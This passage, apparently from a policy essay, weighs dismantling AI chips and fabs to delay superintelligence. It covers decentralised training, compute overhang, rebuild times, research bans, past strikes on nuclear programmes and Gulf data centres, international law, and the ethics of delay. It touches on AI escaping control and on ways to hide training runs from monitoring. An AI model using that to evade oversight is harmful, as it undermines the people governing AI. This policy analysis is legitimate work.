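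A new kind of algorithm could also shorten the delay. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* predicted that researchers would probably find a way to make superhuman AI on modest hardware. This must be possible in principle, because the human brain runs on about 20 watts. But people have tried for decades to copy how the brain learns, with little success, and nobody has a good way to estimate when they might succeed. If they did, none of the figures in the table would apply.

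### Training without a large data centre

Someone who wanted to train a large model after a shutdown might spread the work over many small sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which a developer links several data centres, from decentralised training, in which a community pools its machines with no one in charge.

Both depend on sending a great deal of data between sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that with the simplest method and ordinary home connections, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years to train. A technique called DiLoCo cuts the traffic by a factor of up to 500 by running hundreds of training steps at each site before sharing the results, but it uses computation less efficiently. Splitting the work between eight sites wastes about a third of the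 computation, and a rough extrapolation suggests that a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as one in a single data centre.

By the end of 2025, the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the computation that went into Grok 4, and they have grown since. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) reports that a network of independently owned computers trained a model with 72 billion parameters earlier in the year. In June the company Pluralis used thousands of assorted graphics chips, some from gaming machines, in a training run for a smaller model. Decentralised runs have been growing about 20-fold a year and the largest ordinary runs about fivefold, so if both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in the early 2030s. Epoch AI thinks the software could support runs that large but doubts that the networks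 will have enough chips this decade.

After a shutdown, the AI chips would be gone and the networks would have to rely on gaming cards and home computers. The largest volunteer project so far, Folding@home, simulates proteins for medical research. At its peak it could have performed about 2×10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, one twenty-fifth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Allowing for the sixfold loss of efficiency, training methods would have to become about 150 times as efficient before such a network could match Grok 4. That would take 4.6 years if efficiency tripled every year, or 2.2 years if it increased tenfold every year. But Folding@home recruited its volunteers openly and for a popular cause, which an illegal AI project could not do.

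Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that the researcher Ege Erdil considers it almost impossible to train a leading model across ordinary computers, because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Training across several small data centres is more plausible, and is also the greater danger after a shutdown, because a government could connect a few dozen of its own hidden sites with its own cables.

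Plan A estimates that one leading model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. That is reassuring for now because, as Astral Codex Ten argues, even the Chinese government could not use that many machines in secret. But the share would fall as methods improved. After a hundredfold gain in efficiency, it would be 0.05 to 0.1%. That is still millions of machines, but criminals have secretly taken over millions of computers before.

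Ansari warns that if distributed training keeps growing, governments could lose the ability to detect large training runs within a decade. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored groups of chips, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. A memory limit would help against small data centres. Monitoring traffic would become less useful over time, because methods like DiLoCo are designed to send less of it.

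### The compute overhang

A compute overhang is a stock of hardware that would let AI advance very fast once a restriction ended. If governments can stop either hardware growth or software research but not both, the risk of an overhang is the main reason to stop hardware growth.

Plan A would slow software progress from about 2030 while companies kept building data centres. Forethought calculates that the world's computing power would then grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the scenario's own estimate, ten times more computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be 25 times faster than without the deal if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040. Something that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

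Unused algorithms would accumulate too. Under Plan A, companies publish their new algorithms and regulators decide which ones are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could use all the forbidden ones at once. By then many more companies and countries would have enough hardware to try.

The hardware freeze that Forethought leans towards would avoid this build-up, and dismantling would also shrink the existing stock. If the rule of five also holds for smaller stocks, removing 99% of the chips would stretch a one-year explosion to 25 years. The rule is a rough guess even for the large stocks it was meant for, so 25 years is not a serious forecast, but fewer chips would surely slow an explosion.

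Locking the chips away would not have this advantage. If governments stored 50 million H100-equivalents for five years while methods improved threefold a year, the chips would be about 240 times as useful for training when someone switched them back on as when they were stored.

Forethought concedes that the overhang matters less to the most pessimistic people. Someone who is 99% sure that an intelligence explosion would kill everyone loses little if it happens faster. The argument is strongest for someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and thinks a shortage of chips would otherwise prevent an explosion, so it gives moderates a reason to limit hardware even if they would never support destroying it.

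The main counterargument, from Kokotajlo, is that developers short of chips would lack the computing power for safer but less efficient designs. This is a serious drawback of any plan that limits hardware but lets research continue, and less of a problem if research stops too.

### Rebuilding the factories

If governments destroyed the chips but left the factories open, they would gain very little time. At a production rate of around 11 million H100-equivalents a quarter, manufacturers could replace the whole stock in about 14 months.

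If the factories were gone too, rebuilding the full supply chain would plausibly take a decade or more, but training a dangerous model wouldn't require all of it. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, they would be about 700 times as efficient after six years. A training run that now needs 100,000 H100s for a month would then need about 140 for the same time. A country could make enough weaker chips to match those 140 at a small plant with old equipment, and China already makes AI chips without EUV machines.

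The time it takes to rebuild will shrink as methods improve. Closing ASML and the most advanced fabs might be enough for the first few years, but later governments would have to close or inspect older factories too, including some that make chips for cars and washing machines. This is a good reason to start inspecting those factories early, while a mistake would matter less.

### Estimates of fifteen years to a century

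A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement expects a much longer delay than the table suggests. The commenter favours a version of Plan A that limits the supply of computing power instead of trying to stop algorithmic progress. They think this alone would buy 15 to 30 years in many possible futures, assuming a chip shortage would also slow research considerably.

The factor of 12,500 provides a check on this, at least for a 99% removal and an ability three years away. A 15-year delay would require methods to improve by no more than about 1.9 times a year, and a 30-year delay by no more than about 1.4 times. Epoch AI calculates that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* implies a rate of about 2.2 times a year at the scale of 10²³ FLOP, part of which came from growth in computing power. A 15-year delay is therefore believable if the shortage of chips slows research as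 much as that paper suggests, but a 30-year delay would require research to nearly stall.

Others in online debates about AI policy have suggested that a shutdown could last a century or more. They assume that governments would also stop the development of faster chips and punish anyone who published a more efficient training method that might bring dangerous AI within reach of home computers. They also assume that AI research would carry a stigma like that of nuclear weapons, and that major advances require industrial-scale investment. Opponents reply that within 10 to 15 years, people could train better models than today's on equipment too small to be noticed as a data centre, and that a breakthrough could come from purely theoretical work.

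The delay would last a century only if methods improved by no more than about 10% a year. Research might well be that slow if hardly anyone could get paid for it or had machines to do it on. But such a delay can't be relied on, because governments would have to keep up the restrictions through dozens of elections and changes of leadership, and very few international agreements have lasted that long.

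### Restricting research as well

Slowing research becomes more valuable as governments remove more hardware. Suppose a research ban cut the yearly gain in the efficiency of AI methods from a factor of 3 to about 1.7. Methods would then take 8.4 years to become 100 times as efficient, instead of 4.2. To gain the same extra time through hardware alone, governments would have to find and destroy 99% of the chips that had escaped the first round, leaving about 5,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. That would be extremely hard, so once the first 99% of chips are gone, a moderately effective research ban is probably the easier way to gain time.

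In *The Closing Window*, Barnett thinks governments would need at least some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. This applies to a plan that keeps the chips running under supervision. Governments that had dismantled the chips could wait longer before limiting research. But Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, whereas chips that governments have lost track of are only difficult to find again, which is a strong reason not to leave limits on research until last.

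The commenter who predicted superhuman AI on modest hardware wants to penalize researchers who share new methods and let only people with a security clearance learn about advanced AI. Chinese and American officials would always be present in each other's laboratories. The United States has long restricted what experts may publish about military radar and nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo replied that he was open to the plan if it had enough political support, but that limits on speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. This matters because a shutdown lasting many years would need the public to keep believing in the danger.

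Another participant argued that if somebody discovered a way to build superintelligence with very few chips, both governments would know about it and each could secretly use it. The commenter estimated a 95% chance that humanity would then be extinct within three years, but still preferred this to letting everyone have the method. A complete ban on the research would be safer than allowing it in secret, because fewer people would be looking for such a method.

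Dismantling the hardware would make a research ban easier to enforce. Most AI researchers would lose their jobs and the machines they experiment on, and would presumably find other work. Governments could then focus on the few who continued, without restricting most of computer science.

Barnett points out that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI could do the research without people, and officials could not interview a model running on hidden chips. According to Tadepalli, AI companies already report that their models speed up the companies' research. Every new model that leaks or is released publicly before a shutdown would give people with leftover chips a better AI researcher to start with.

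## What past strikes show about destroying technology by force

If governments could not agree to remove AI hardware, or if one of them broke an agreement, another might try to destroy the hardware by force. No state is known to have bombed a data centre to stop AI. The closest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes and from the Gulf, where Iran has hit commercial data centres since March 2026 as part of a wider war.

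Governments have often considered bombing a rival's nuclear sites but have seldom done so. The Belfer Center's 2011 policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* counts only three attacks that singled out such sites. The Allies sabotaged a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43, and Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007.

### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building near Baghdad. The Israeli government feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer.

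The strike destroyed the Osiraq reactor, but Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, doubts that this substantially delayed an Iraqi bomb, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. It was also under international inspection. According to the Belfer Center's brief, Iraq wanted the reactor for the know-how, which would have been useful if the country later acquired a more suitable one without inspectors.

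Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack on Osirak set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. It also forced Iraq to enrich uranium, a harder and slower technical route. One of Iraq's methods used giant electromagnets, a technique the United States had given up after the 1940s. The programme was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

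Nobody can know what Iraq would have done without the raid. It was already at war with Iran and might have started a weapons programme anyway. But the raid did not end Iraq's nuclear ambitions. Farley, in *Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor*, credits the 1991 Gulf War, which took a large international army, with effectively ending the programme.

Syria is a better example for supporters of force, because it never rebuilt the reactor it lost in 2007. The Belfer Center's brief offers a likely explanation: a country with little nuclear industry may find rebuilding too expensive and struggle to find a supplier, whereas one that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster and has a new reason to want a deterrent. In AI, a country that relied on a few thousand smuggled chips would be in Syria's position, unlike China, which designs and makes its own.

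### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Natanz in Iran. It made them spin at harmful speeds while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Most experts believe the United States and Israel built the worm, though neither government has admitted this.

Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the time of the sabotage, though some of them might have broken anyway. It soon replaced them and kept enriching uranium, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000. Some American officials thought the sabotage had delayed Iran by up to two years, but many outside experts thought the delay was much shorter.

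Stuxnet is the most encouraging case for anyone who hopes sabotage could slow a rival's AI project without a war. As far as anyone knows, it killed nobody, and Iran did not respond with military force. But it worked partly because the Iranians didn't know about it and could blame faulty machines. Under MAIM, states would announce the threat in advance, which would give their rivals time to prepare.

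Stuxnet also spread to tens of thousands of computers outside Iran, where anyone could study it. Iran expanded its own hacking forces, and American officials blamed it for attacks on American banks and on the oil company Saudi Aramco over the next few years. Iran might have done this anyway, but the worm gave it a motive and an example to follow.

### The strikes on Iran since 2025

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, judges in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that the attacks affected seven declared facilities that had held nuclear material.

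American intelligence agencies had estimated that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months if it decided to. After the strikes, they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and two months of fighting did not change the estimate. Most of the American attacks were on conventional military targets, and few important nuclear sites remained that aircraft could easily destroy.

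The estimate of six extra months measures only how fast Iran could build a bomb if it tried. Nearly a year and a half after the first strikes, there is no sign that it has built one. Business Standard's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes* reports that in October 2026 the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* reports that Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, had earlier testified that Iran was not trying to rebuild its enrichment programme.

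This is good evidence that bombing stopped enrichment at the known plants. It is weaker evidence that bombing prevented a weapon, because Iran may not have been about to build one. American intelligence and the IAEA both believe that Iran stopped developing a warhead in 2003.

The main drawback was that outsiders could no longer monitor the programme. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA then withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran agreed in September 2025 to let them back but cancelled the agreement in November. Inspectors have since visited the Bushehr power station but none of the bombed plants.

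Nobody outside Iran can confirm where its most highly enriched uranium is. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it on the day the bombing began, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen, and the IAEA was still "increasingly concerned" about it last month, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The American government has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, including much that inspectors used to collect routinely.

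Iran now argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. It has also accused its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for air strikes, and both wars followed critical IAEA findings. Iranian politicians are debating whether to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though the foreign ministry said in late November that it had received no decision to withdraw, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

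An AI treaty that required countries to declare their data centres would have the same difficulty, because an attacker could use the declarations to choose targets. A government that expects an attack therefore has a reason to leave some sites out. This is a serious problem for mutually assured compute destruction, which requires each country to reveal its hardware to the rival most likely to destroy it.

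The war also spread far beyond nuclear sites. Iran restricted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and caused a global energy crisis. An April truce failed in July. That month, American intelligence analysts concluded that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

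Israel also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". He thinks the killings made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. Krueger's plan also depends on destroying know-how, but he would break up TSMC's teams without killing anyone, by closing the company and compensating its owners.

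### The data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported damage to the buildings and their power supply, and water damage from firefighting, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026).

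Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, an industry body, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because it did work for the American military. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the American military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, but the military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its work.

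The strikes affected civilians by causing outages in banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery. AWS advised its customers to move to other regions, and most did. In April further disruption took AWS's whole Bahrain region offline. In July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's site there with cruise missiles, in response to American air strikes on a nuclear power station that Iran was building at Darkhovin. Nobody had independently verified the claim when AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain* reported it.

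On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover anything its customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, quotes the company as saying that the damage in Bahrain was more than its backup systems were designed to withstand. AWS is replacing the equipment in the Emirates and has promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

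These attacks support one part of the case for MAIM, which is that data centres are easy to damage and slow to repair. A few drones did damage that one of the world's richest companies had not repaired six months later. But the attacks give little support to the idea that such damage would stop AI. AWS operates in 39 regions, and its customers carried on elsewhere. Nothing suggests that the strikes delayed a leading AI model, though Iran wasn't trying to delay one.

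Strikes may still affect where companies build. The long outage is testing the Gulf states' multibillion-dollar technology plans, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). If investors are scared off, they will most likely put their chips in a safer country.

### Hardware that governments gave up by agreement

Governments have destroyed far more weapons by agreement than in preventive strikes. The United States and the Soviet Union took three years to carry out their 1987 missile treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, and its members finished destroying about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. Inspectors confirmed the destruction throughout.

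The 2015 nuclear deal is a more direct comparison because it dealt with the same Iranian programme. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, sent nearly all its enriched uranium abroad and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. American officials calculated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. The later estimates are of the time needed for a complete weapon, which is slightly different, but the deal gained at least as much time as the 2025 strikes did, and the inspectors stayed.

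The Iran nuclear deal began to unravel when the United States left it in 2018. Iran had put most of its surplus centrifuges into storage, and it later took some of them out again. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile, but the original missiles had been destroyed decades earlier. This supports Krueger's preference for destroying chips over locking them up.

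Countries sometimes agree to disarm under threat. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 while the United States was threatening air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Bombing could not have removed them as safely. But Syria had not declared everything, and in 2017 investigators blamed its government for an attack with the nerve agent sarin that killed more than 80 people. An incomplete declaration of AI chips could be just as dangerous.

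Agreement would also be harder to reach on AI chips than it was on chemical weapons or nuclear missiles. Most armies saw little use for chemical weapons by then, and the superpowers had thousands of nuclear missiles besides the ones they gave up. AI chips are among the most valuable equipment in the world, and their owners expect them to become more useful. Governments would need to be far more frightened of AI than they are now to give up the chips as willingly.

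### What international law allows

The UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force to deal with a threat to peace, and a state can defend itself if attacked. Many lawyers would also allow pre-emption, which means striking first at an attacker who is about to strike. Far fewer would allow a preventive strike against a danger that might arise later.

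The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the Osirak raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter, though Israel's defenders called it pre-emptive. The IAEA's members have also passed resolutions stating that any armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates the Charter's principles. Israel faced little lasting punishment, and Farley thinks the raid gradually came to seem "respectable". So the law has not reliably stopped preventive strikes, though it gives other countries a reason to refuse to help with them.

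A large training run is not an armed attack, even if it is reckless. A government that bombed one would have to argue that superintelligence was an imminent danger comparable to an invasion, and no court or UN Security Council resolution has accepted such an argument. The safest legal route would be authorisation from the Council. It could approve action against a small country, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, so it would never approve an attack on the first two, which have the most AI hardware.

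A treaty could help justify strikes legally if its members agreed in advance that others may destroy their data centres after a breach. Lawyers would still argue about whether that consent was valid if the government withdrew it just before a strike. The consent also would not cover countries outside the treaty, which Yudkowsky would threaten too. MAIM faces a further problem because the UN Charter's ban on threats covers any threat to do something that would itself be illegal.

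A separate body of law, the law of armed conflict, governs how countries fight, regardless of who started the war. They may attack only military objectives. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A data centre that serves banks and shops is a civilian building, but it can become a lawful target if an army also uses it. Even then, an attack is illegal if the attacker expects the harm to civilians to be out of proportion to the military gain. The attacker must also take precautions to limit that harm.

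Whether Iran could lawfully attack the Bahrain site therefore depends on what the American military was doing there, which neither Amazon nor the military has fully explained. Retaliation for Darkhovin would not by itself justify the attack. Lawyers also disagree about whether lost data counts as damage to civilian property. If it doesn't, an attacker could ignore data loss, one of the worst effects of these strikes.

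These rules are a poor fit for a strike against AI. A company building superintelligence might be doing nothing for its country's army, so its data centre could legally count as a civilian building, however dangerous the project. Destroying it might save humanity, but that is not a military advantage in the legal sense. Governments that want the option of such a strike should negotiate a specific rule for it. Whether the strike could be morally right is a separate question.

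### How far the comparison with AI holds

Chips, like centrifuges, are scarce and take skill to make, but in some ways force would work better against chips. Iran makes its own centrifuges, whereas very few countries can make advanced AI chips, so most countries that lost their chips in an air strike would have to buy more. One strike might set such a country back for years if the world's chip factories had already closed, but if they were still open, it could order new chips, as Amazon is doing in the Emirates.

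The comparison is much less favourable when we consider what would survive an attack. Iran's uranium is dangerous because it may have survived the bombing, but it is a single stockpile that shrinks with use. Copies of an AI model could be in several countries before an attack. Amazon's customers permanently lost only data they had stored nowhere else, and an AI company would keep its best model in more than one place.

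Knowing when to strike an AI project, already a weakness of MAIM, would be harder than it was with Iran's nuclear program. Inspectors had measured most of Iran's uranium, and weapons designers know how much a bomb needs, yet governments still disagreed about how close Iran was to having one.

Destroying data centers would hurt civilians more than destroying a research reactor did. The outages in the Gulf came from damage to a few sites, and companies elsewhere had spare capacity. An attack large enough to slow AI worldwide would hit many sites at once and leave customers with nowhere to move. Attacking sites that only train models would harm civilians less, but owners can use the same chips for training one week and for running a hospital's software the next.

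The greatest difference between past strikes and an attack on AI hardware in China or the United States is that Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons. China now has hundreds of warheads, and the United States has thousands. During the Cold War, the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb, but decided against it. Even without nuclear weapons, Iran disrupted the world's oil supply and knocked out data centres in two neighbouring countries. Even Yudkowsky's example of a secret data centre in North Korea has no close precedent, because no government is known to have bombed a nuclear-armed country to stop it from developing a technology.

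## When a government could rightly adopt such a measure

Most proposals to remove AI hardware involve no fighting. But even a government that closed chip factories by law and paid the owners would take something valuable from people who had mostly done nothing wrong. The usual justification is that the closures would prevent more harm than they caused.

### Comparing the risks

On this view, removing the hardware is right if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than its cost plus the new risks it creates, such as a nuclear war over enforcement or a permanent dictatorship. Each is measured as a share of what is at stake, with extinction counting as a loss of 100%. The table shows two cases with invented numbers. In both, the measure removes two-fifths of the original risk.

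| | Illustration A | Illustration B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the measure | 10% | 2% |
| Risk with the measure | 6% | 1.2% |
| Fall in risk | 4 points | 0.8 points |
| New risks | 1 point | 1 point |
| Cost | 2 points | 2 points |
| Balance | +1 point (passes) | −2.2 points (fails) |

On these terms, the measure passes only if the original risk is above 7.5%. Two people with the same values could therefore disagree about dismantling only because one puts the risk at 10% and the other at 2%. Doubling the new risks in Illustration A would also eliminate the gain.

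A loss of 2% is plausible. If each year without advanced AI led to 10 million avoidable deaths, a ten-year delay would result in deaths equal to about 1.2% of the people now alive, not counting any economic loss.

The fall in risk is harder to estimate because the estimate has to cover the whole future, and it depends on what people do during the delay. If governments removed the chips for ten years and then let the same race resume, they would have postponed the danger without reducing it.

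Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as that year's safety research reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk those other dangers add. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. It would be rational for selfish people who value their own survival to accept even more risk, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to AI companies.

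### The parody about destroying all technology

Matthew Barnett's *Shutting down AI is not enough. We need to destroy all technology* (2023) is an April Fool's joke posted on LessWrong three days after Yudkowsky's article in *Time*. (This is not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*.) It imitates the article's style and calls for destroying all technology, even sharpened stones, arguing that any exception would make somebody more likely to rebuild civilisation and train an AI. It also calls for people to eat less with each generation, in case natural selection keeps making them cleverer.

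A commenter called Portia thought the joke had a point. People who fear AI, Portia wrote, weigh a horrifying scenario of low or unknown probability against damage that is certain, and give the scenario more weight no matter how unlikely it is. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Portia prefers measures whose immediate, known effects are also good.

The measure in the parody would fail the expected-value test. Without farming or medicine, nearly all of today's eight billion people would die, so destroying technology would cause most of the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

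People who want to stop AI also deny that the risk is tiny. In a 2023 forum post, Leahy and Gabe put the chance that everyone dies at more than 10% unless AI development stops. They may be wrong, but that would be a dispute about their estimate rather than about whether it is fanatical to act on a tiny risk.

Nobody has data on how often superintelligence kills its makers, so the probability is unknown, which is different from being tiny. A government can still work backwards to a threshold, as with the 7.5% above, and ask whether the evidence makes the risk at least that high. It has to treat the dangers of its own plan the same way, because nobody has data on how often a worldwide hardware ban leads to war or dictatorship either.

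Portia's objection is hardest to answer when an argument relies on enormous future populations, which Haldar also complained about. One safeguard is to require that the argument also justify the measure for people alive now, but their interests may favour building superintelligence fairly soon.

### People whom AI might save

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people who already exist. Because about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence, he compares developing it to having risky surgery for a fatal illness.

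He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At a 20-year-old's death rate, people would live about 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97%. If a safe superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below 33%.

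Few people would accept a 97% chance of death, however long they would live if they survived. Bostrom also allows x to stand for the share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the same calculation would justify killing 97% of people so that the rest could live for centuries, so total years of life are a poor guide on their own. His later models give less weight to extra years for someone who already has many, which makes the best delays somewhat longer.

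His model of when to launch is more useful. Each year of waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the danger, but people die in the meantime. If research cut the danger by a tenth every year, his basic formula gives a wait of about nine years from a starting risk of 50%, eight months from 20%, and no wait from 10%. In the first two cases, people would launch with the risk still at about 19%, because another year of research would then save no more people than would die of ordinary causes during that year.

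These waits are probably too short. The formula assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which fits an average of 40 remaining years of life. But about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year (170,000 people a day), because most people are far from old age. With a realistic death rate, people would wait until the risk was about 6%, and the nine-year wait would grow to about 20 years.

Even so, the result is a delay of years or decades, whereas Krueger wants an indefinite stop. In Bostrom's basic model, never launching is best only if the starting risk is extremely high and safety research hardly reduces it. Krueger's view that nobody has a dependable plan for controlling superintelligence comes close to assuming both conditions, which means that much of his disagreement with Bostrom is about facts.

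They also disagree about when to stop. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test that system itself. He would therefore move quickly to that point and pause there for months or a few years. This requires somebody to recognise the right moment and be able to stop, and Bostrom admits that any company's lead is only a few months. Krueger thinks nobody knows when AI becomes dangerous, in which case developers could easily miss the moment.

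The old, the sick and the poor have less time to wait for AI's benefits and less to lose from a gamble on it, so Bostrom thinks a government that gives priority to the worst off should accept a shorter delay. Häggström, who is 58, disagrees. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls such accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

A government that dismantled the chips would be blocking a possible rescue of patients AI might have cured. That is worse than failing to pay for a rescue, though it is not killing them. The government could not compensate people who died waiting, but it could spend far more on ordinary medical research, which would make a long delay easier to justify. Bostrom thinks that if people were confident that ageing would soon slow by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence.

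Governments also have a duty to protect people alive today from AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the human right to life obliges states to regulate AI that could cause human extinction, and that no aim, such as medical research or national defence, could justify development that led to it. This argument supports strict rules, but it doesn't show that they should include destroying chips.

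### Later generations

Bostrom planned to analyse the risk to humanity's whole future as well, but he says in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he might never do it. In the online discussion of the paper, he told critics that he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people as his overall view. In 2003 he showed that if future people count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile as long as they make extinction less likely.

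A simpler argument for considering later generations also exists, and it doesn't depend on huge numbers. If people in 2100 wanted AI, they could rebuild the chip factories, whereas nobody could reverse extinction. This is a strong reason for dismantling, but only if later generations would be free to change course.

Bostrom doubts that governments would lift a ban meant to stop AI. The people in charge might always be healthy and comfortable enough to prefer waiting a little longer. A worldwide ban would also leave no country where development could continue and prove the fears wrong. Governments could reduce the risk of a permanent ban by setting a date for reviewing it and saying in advance what would lift it. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) quotes, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public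 buy-in". It sets no review date, so the ban could last forever if scientists never agreed.

A permanent ban might not be so bad. H.F., writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why humanity couldn't accept life without advanced AI for 10,000 years or more, with everyone growing old and dying within about a century. Most of the people H.F. had asked thought this would be a poor future, but it is roughly the life people have always had, and far better than extinction. In January 2024 H.F. added that permanently stopping technological progress no longer seemed realistic, though that doesn't mean it would be bad.

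### Necessity, success and authority

Philosophers and lawyers have long had tests for when a state may go to war. The United Nations' *A more secure world* (2004), a report by a panel of senior statesmen and officials, lists five questions for the Security Council:

- Is the threat clear and serious enough?
- Is stopping it the main purpose of the action?
- Has the Council explored every peaceful option?
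- Would the action use the minimum force necessary?
- Does it have a reasonable chance of success, without being likely to do more harm than inaction?

Most of these questions also make sense for a government that wants to take chips from their owners by law.

The question about peaceful options is the hardest for Krueger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proportionality roughly means that an action is better than doing nothing, while necessity compares it with other ways of meeting the threat. Suppose that in Illustration A a register of chips and a cap on training would lower the risk from 10% to 7%, with half a point of new risk and half a point of cost. The net benefit would be two points, twice that of dismantling. The government should then choose these measures, even though dismantling would be better than nothing. To justify dismantling, Krueger must show that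 milder measures would be much less effective or would soon collapse.

Under the encyclopedia's account of last resort, a government may reject a gentler option that is less likely to work if the harm that option would avoid is too small to make up for its lower chance of success. The government therefore doesn't have to show that every gentler option is hopeless or try each one first, particularly if a failed attempt would take years in which companies kept installing chips.

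Illustration A also assumes the plan works. If it could instead collapse and leave the risk at 10%, after the government had paid the full cost and run all the new risks, the chance of success would have to be above 75% to justify the plan. A well-verified agreement between the United States and China might reach that, but an American shutdown without China almost certainly wouldn't.

Air strikes are much harder to justify. According to the encyclopedia, a preventive war could be right in principle, but people almost always overestimate what force will achieve and overlook its unintended consequences. The record in Iraq and Iran largely supports this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This would make a preventive war less likely but also lead them to underestimate the danger of AI escaping control.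 In a crisis, they might misjudge their chances while making rushed decisions with large amounts of AI-generated data.

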